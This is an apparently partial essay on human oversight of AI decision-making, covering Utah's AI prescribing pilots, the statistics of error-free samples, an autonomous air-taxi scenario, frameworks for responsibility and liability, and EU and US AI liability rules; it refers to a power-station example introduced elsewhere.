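Nolla Health began its one-year pilot on 5 October 2026. The company describes it as the first US pilot in which a state regulator has authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes. The approved drugs include tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin.

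Oversight loosens in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect | Not stated |

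To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah office also requires the system to have missed no "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription or sends the patient to a physician.

In stage 1, physicians authorise each prescription. From stage 2, the AI issues prescriptions under approval that people gave in advance. A patient could then use the wrong cream for about a week before a physician reads the case, and in stage 3 a physician might never read it. If the AI made one serious mistake a month, a 10% sample would include one every ten months on average. A mistake that caused a side effect would be reviewed sooner only if somebody reported the side effect.

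### What 100 cases without an error show

An AI that makes no errors on its first 100 patients could still have a true error rate well above zero. If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons as a reminder that a run of operations without a complication does not mean the risk is zero. They gave it for samples of more than 30.

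The upper limit is therefore about 3% with 100 error-free cases and about 0.6% with 500. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free cases. The test with 59 cracks relied on the same calculation.

The rule applies only if the count is zero, but Nolla's 95% target allows some disagreement. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10% at the same level of confidence. Some of these disagreements might be harmless, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams.

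The count also has to be limited to patients who should trigger a hard stop, because the others provide no evidence of how often the system misses one. If only ten of the first 100 patients who apply should trigger a hard stop, and the system stops all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run.

Utah's change to another pilot addresses a similar problem. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and its agreement originally let it advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs has to reach 250 separately. If there were ten equally common groups, 250 error-free renewals under the old rule would have meant 25 in each, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 11% in any one group. With 250 error-free renewals in each group, the limit is 1.2%.

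Reviewers may also miss errors. If they catch only 60% of them, the upper limit on the error rate after 100 cases with no errors found rises from 3% to 5%.

Even perfect reviewers could not make up for several other gaps:

- Errors may cluster. If the system misjudges one skin tone, a hundred patients who mostly have other skin tones may not reveal it.
- Some harm appears later. A photograph might show an early skin cancer that the AI and the physicians all overlook.
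- The system or its patients may change. After an update, the earlier cases describe a version that Nolla no longer uses.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, pointed to more than 10,000 cases the company tested before launch. If the system made no errors on 10,000 cases, the upper limit on its error rate would be 0.03%. But those tests may not show how paying customers answer questions about pregnancy, or how their skin reacts to the treatment.

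The upper limit can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. After 500 patients without a serious adverse event, a limit of 0.6% would allow for up to 300 events among 50,000 patients, but it doesn't predict that many. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using cautious upper limits in later decisions can backfire, and recommends including existing knowledge. Suppose experience with these creams suggests one serious event per 1,000 patients, and analysts give that experience the weight of 1,000 cases. Adding 500 patients without an event lowers the estimate to one in 1,500. That estimate depends on the AI choosing suitable patients about as well as the earlier physicians did.

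### An air taxi in a storm

A passenger aircraft without a pilot on board would rely much more heavily on pre-set limits. In *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong imagines an autonomous air taxi above a dense city. A thunderstorm blocks its route, communications deteriorate and another aircraft enters the same corridor. Yi asks whether the onboard AI, a remote operator or air traffic control should decide what the air taxi does next.

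Under current US rules, a pilot needs an amended clearance before leaving a route that air traffic control has cleared, except in an emergency or in response to a collision avoidance instruction. If the same rule applied to the air taxi, a remote pilot could request the new route and a controller could approve it, as long as they could communicate with each other and with the aircraft.

Yi proposes that regulators and operators sort decisions into those that AI may make by itself, those that a person must confirm, and emergency decisions that AI may make at once and people review afterwards. Existing rules do not yet do this, but the proposal suggests how the flight could work:

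- While the storm is ten minutes away, the software proposes a new route, the remote operator confirms it and the controller amends the clearance.
- If the radio link fails, the aircraft follows an alternative route that the operator and air traffic control approved before take-off, so controllers know where it will go.
- If a collision is seconds away, the aircraft turns immediately and the operator reviews the decision after landing.

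If an operator must confirm every new route, aircraft could wait too long when many need one at once. Suppose one remote operator supervises ten air taxis and needs 90 seconds to check each new route. On a clear day, the operator might confirm a few changes an hour. If a storm blocks all ten routes, the last aircraft waits 15 minutes, and its battery may not last that long. Approving alternative routes before take-off would avoid the queue, but each alternative needs a condition that cancels it, such as the storm moving into its path.

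Somebody also has to define what counts as the safest route. One route might expose four passengers to turbulence, while another takes the aircraft over a crowded stadium. The onboard AI could estimate both risks within a second, but the people who set its priorities have already decided how to weigh passengers against people on the ground. A regulator should approve that choice, because the people in the stadium have no say in the air taxi company's decisions.

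### Who may change the limits

Pre-set limits leave people in charge only if someone can change them. Ideally, stopping the automation should be easier than giving it more freedom, because a mistaken stop usually costs less than a mistaken extension. The Utah pilot mostly follows this pattern, and the station could too:

| Change | The acne pilot | The station's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the limits | The state AI office, the state licensing division and Nolla, in writing | The director, with the chief engineer's agreement |
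| Suspend automatic action | Follows a severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach | Any operator on shift |
| Withdraw permission | The AI office, at any time and for any reason | The director or the head of generation |
| Extend the term | The AI office, for 12 months at a time and at most twice | The director, after reviewing the record |

A suspension in Utah returns the system to full physician review, so patients can still get treatment. Tightening the rules can be harder than ending the pilot, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties, including Nolla, to sign any amendment to the company's plan. But the office can end the agreement, which gives Nolla a strong reason to sign.

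The dispute over Utah's Doctronic pilot shows that the people best placed to see a danger may lack the authority to stop it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day because physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They described the board's role as advisory and the AI office's authority to modify or cancel the pilot as "absolute". In July, the board still wanted the pilot stopped, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*.

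The officials had a good argument for that stage, since a renewal could not reach a pharmacy without a physician's approval, but it will not apply once Doctronic moves to later review. The AI office aims to foster innovation as well as protect the public, so it has some reason to keep pilots going. The state could let the board suspend automatic prescribing for, say, 30 days, while leaving the final decision with the office. The office has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and describes the board's role as substantial, but the role is still advisory.

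### Whether enough limits can empty human authority

Supporters of wider limits regard setting them as a legitimate use of human authority. A director who tells the night shift which faults to handle without calling keeps the right to decide, and letting software handle those faults can be a similar decision. Yi argues that manually approving every AI decision would defeat the point of automation and could create safety risks. Utah's AI office emphasises that an agreement covers one company, one product and one defined set of tasks, and that the state can end it.

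Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, described Utah's approach as "giving something that is not human a medical license", according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. The AI office disagrees because each prescription goes out under the licence of a physician who oversees the system. In the acne pilot's last stage, however, that physician may have seen only one in ten of the prescriptions.

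The critics' argument becomes stronger as permissions accumulate. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that the state had added three pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. Fadul told KSL he hoped Nolla's system would one day treat patients as young as 13, and saw promise in radiology, influenza and urinary infections. Each extension might be reasonable, but each successful pilot makes the next one easier to approve.

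The same could happen at the company whose AI tools make 200 recommendations a day. Suppose each new limit lets automation handle 10% of the decisions that people still make. After 20 such limits, people would make only about 24 decisions a day. Managers would have approved each limit without anyone deciding that people should make only 12% of the decisions. The company should therefore keep a register of all its limits and have someone senior approve their combined effect, much as NASA requires managers to track how accepted risks add up.

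Supporters are right that a permission people can withdraw is different from a surrender of authority, provided that withdrawing it is practical. If the station's crew has not managed the generator's load by hand for five years, the director may have no safe way to switch off the automatic cuts, even with the right to do so. The station could test this by switching them off for one week each year and letting the crew make the cuts, with the fixed protection software still running. If the crew could not manage that week safely, the director would have little choice but to renew the limits.

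## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision causes harm

A director who can no longer switch off the automatic cuts may still take the blame if one of them injures somebody. Whether that would be fair depends partly on what "responsible" means. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four meanings. The University of York group, which includes engineers, lawyers and philosophers, bases them on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

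- Causal responsibility: someone's act or omission was one of the causes of the harm.
- Role responsibility: someone's job gave them a task or duty, such as preventing the harm.
- Moral responsibility: others can fairly ask someone to justify what they did, and may be right to blame them.
- Legal liability: the law can punish someone or make them pay.

To be answerable for a harm, a person must have caused it and been able to act differently and to foresee the result. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered harm of that kind. The law can also make someone pay who did nothing wrong. For instance, an employer usually has to compensate people whom an employee negligently injures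 at work.

An AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot have duties, deserve blame or be liable. No legal system treats AI as a legal person, and in their view an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise. An inquiry that concludes only that the AI was wrong has therefore not yet identified anyone who can answer for the harm.

### When the generator fails

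Suppose a contractor connected a vibration sensor to the wrong bearing during the generator's last repair, and the inspector certified the generator without checking. The tool receives healthy readings and estimates a 2% chance of failure, when the true chance is 10%. Its software detects that the vibration and temperature readings disagree, but the maker designed it not to display this. The shift manager authorises the crew to keep the generator running, an operator keeps it at full load, and a bearing breaks and injures a worker.

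Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the harm. Everyone in this example meets that test, but they differ in other ways:

| Who | Part in causing the failure | Duty | When blame would be fair | Likely legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Kept the generator at full load | Follow procedure and report signs of trouble | They ignored a sign they could see | Small, because the employer usually pays |
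| Shift manager | Authorised running | Check the conditions for running | They had the temperature readings and enough time, but did not look | Small, unless the conduct was criminal |
| Tool maker | Hid the mismatch | Test the tool and tell users its limits | It should have known that users needed the warning | Negligence or product liability claims |
| Certifier | Passed a machine with a misplaced sensor | Confirm the sensor's position | They could have checked and did not | Negligence claims and professional discipline |
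| AI tool | Produced the 2% estimate | None, only a task | Never | None |

The operator was closest to the accident but probably deserves the least blame. How much the shift manager deserves depends on the working conditions. Porter and colleagues suggest that a fair duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. A duty to check every estimate is not achievable if the check takes ten minutes and the manager has three. The director accepted a 2% risk, not a 10% one, but would still have to explain why the station relied on the estimate without an independent check.

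With so many people involved, each can blame someone else. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) proposes mapping, before an accident happens, who has which safety tasks and what they need to do them. At the station, a map might have shown that the contractor and the inspector each expected the other to confirm the sensor's position. Staff who did their tasks diligently could also use the records to defend themselves. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and Fearnley, 2025) suggests including such maps in the evidence that a system is safe.

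Ryan and colleagues reject leaving gaps in responsibility alone, because unclear duties can expose people to unfair blame and make it harder to learn from accidents. They discuss a contrary argument by Munch that some gaps might be welcome, because they can spare individuals unfair blame and the burden of deciding.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out when the control system signalled the valve to close. The operators misread the plant's condition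 and took much of the blame.

Porter and colleagues describe a legal counterpart, the "liability sink". Injured people often sue the nearest person because that is easiest, so a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation may bear all the liability for a faulty system. One study they cite advises that, until product liability law changes, healthcare organisations use only tools that present information without recommending anything. That might protect staff less than it appears to, because most managers would probably still keep running if the station's tool displayed "2%" without adding "keep running".

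In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

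Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent. She could have watched the road and braked, so she had more control than the people Elish's term describes best. But she alone bore the criminal blame, which was unfair given the well-documented engineering failures.

### Whether a named owner makes people careful

The case for naming one person is that people take more care when they expect to explain their decisions. An experiment by Skitka and colleagues supports this. Students doing simulated flight tasks made fewer omission and commission errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

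The results for professionals are less encouraging. In Mosier and colleagues' simulator research, telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Adding a manager's name to a form might therefore change little.

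Elish's concern is compatible with the students' results, because accountability can only encourage checks that people are able to make. A shift manager who has the temperature readings and ten minutes to study them may check them more carefully if they expect questions later. If the software hides the mismatch and the manager has no other readings, naming the manager as the person responsible only determines who is blamed.

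The mistakes people have to answer for also affect what they decide. On the earlier figures for damage and lost output, running at a 2% risk is cheaper than stopping. But a manager who would lose their job over a failure and hear nothing about a needless stop has good reason to stop every time. The station should therefore review needless stops as well as failures.

### What EU law requires of makers and users

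The European Union's AI Act divides human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
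- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it and bring it safely to a stop.

People must be able to reject an AI system's output, but they generally do not have to approve each one. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

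Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system may present a risk, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

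In the generator example, hiding the mismatch would mainly be the maker's failure under Article 14, because it prevented the manager from interpreting the 2% correctly. Giving the manager three minutes for a ten-minute check would be closer to the station's failure under Article 26. Neither article determines who may accept the risk of running the generator, so the company still has to assign that authority, subject to any other law.

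These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, including safety components in the supply of electricity;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

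The amendments left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but the articles will not apply to some systems. If another EU product law gives equivalent protection, the European Commission may limit how Article 14, but not Article 26, applies to the products concerned. Models on the market before the relevant date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers units sold later. A station could therefore buy an exempt tool in 2029 if the maker first sold that model in early 2027.

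The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component to exclude tools that only optimise performance, unless their failure would endanger people's health and safety. The vibration tool would probably still count even if its maker marketed it as a way to save on maintenance, because a wrong estimate could expose workers to a breaking generator.

Regulators enforce the Act mainly through fines, which do not compensate victims. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with AI agents.

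A revised EU directive on product liability fills part of the gap. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the directive covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, so the injured worker could claim against the maker of a defective tool without proving negligence. The station could not use the directive to recover the cost of the generator, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes.

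### Proposals in the United States

People in the US can already sue under state negligence and product liability law. Several federal proposals would change the position for AI, but as of early December 2026 none was law:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
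- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods. VentureBeat reported that it would keep the usual malpractice standards for doctors, engineers and other professionals.

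The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require AI companies to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Under the outline announced in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), violators would face civil penalties and states could adopt stronger protections. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so injured people would still need a way to claim compensation.

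The draft might not help the worker at the power station. It concerns frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and a specialised vibration tool may not use one. Even if the tool did, a court might not regard a 2% estimate as an action against a third party, because people decided to keep the machine running. The case would be clearer if the tool changed the generator's output by itself and injured a neighbour.

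If developers are liable for what their models do but not for what customers approve, they may ask customers to click "approve" on everything. Customers would then be liable even for decisions nobody had time to check, which would make the approver a liability sink.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants states to go further and has drafted a model product liability bill. The institute argues that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they have access to the training data, test results and controls, and that they routinely use contracts to shift liability to their business customers. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, and void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses. Victims could still bring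 ordinary negligence claims, including against careless customers.

### Whether the maker's liability weakens the user's decision right

When the tool's maker has to pay for a failure, the station still decides whether the generator runs, but it can become less careful. Suppose the maker had to pay 80% of the cost of every failure, whatever the cause. The station's own loss from a failure would fall from 10 million to 2 million. Since a stop costs 0.4 million, stopping would save the station money only when the risk of failure was above 20%, instead of 4%. The director could knowingly run the generator at a 15% risk to avoid the cost of a stop, even though the expected total loss would be 1.5 million.

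If the maker paid nothing for failures, it would have too little reason to improve the tool. A warning about mismatched readings might cost 1 million to develop and prevent one failure a year that would cost its customers 10 million. The customers would receive almost all the benefit, although the maker might still add the warning to protect its reputation.

Dividing liability according to who made the mistake avoids both problems. If the tool correctly shows 15% and the director keeps running, the station should bear the whole loss. If the tool shows 2% because its maker hid a mismatch, the maker should bear a large share. The director would still have reason to stop at 4%, and the maker would have reason to display the warning. Courts would often struggle to tell the director's mistakes from the maker's, especially when a failure was just bad luck. Logs of what the tool detected and displayed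 would help them.

Makers held liable might seek more control by locking the tool's settings or refusing to pay if the customer had ever overridden a recommendation. The director would keep the formal right to decide, but overriding the tool would put the station's compensation at risk. A maker that paid for missed failures but not for needless stops might also overstate the chance of failure. If the tool reported 5% instead of 2%, the station would pass its 4% threshold and stop unnecessarily.

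On balance, holding makers liable for their own errors supports the user's right to decide, because it encourages makers to tell users what they need to know. Disclosure alone would not be enough, because under a safe harbour like the RISE Act's, a developer might disclose a weakness in a long technical document and leave an engineer or doctor to bear the consequences. The station should therefore negotiate a contract that holds the maker liable for defects and undisclosed limits, lets staff override the tool without losing cover, and gives investigators access to its records after a failure.
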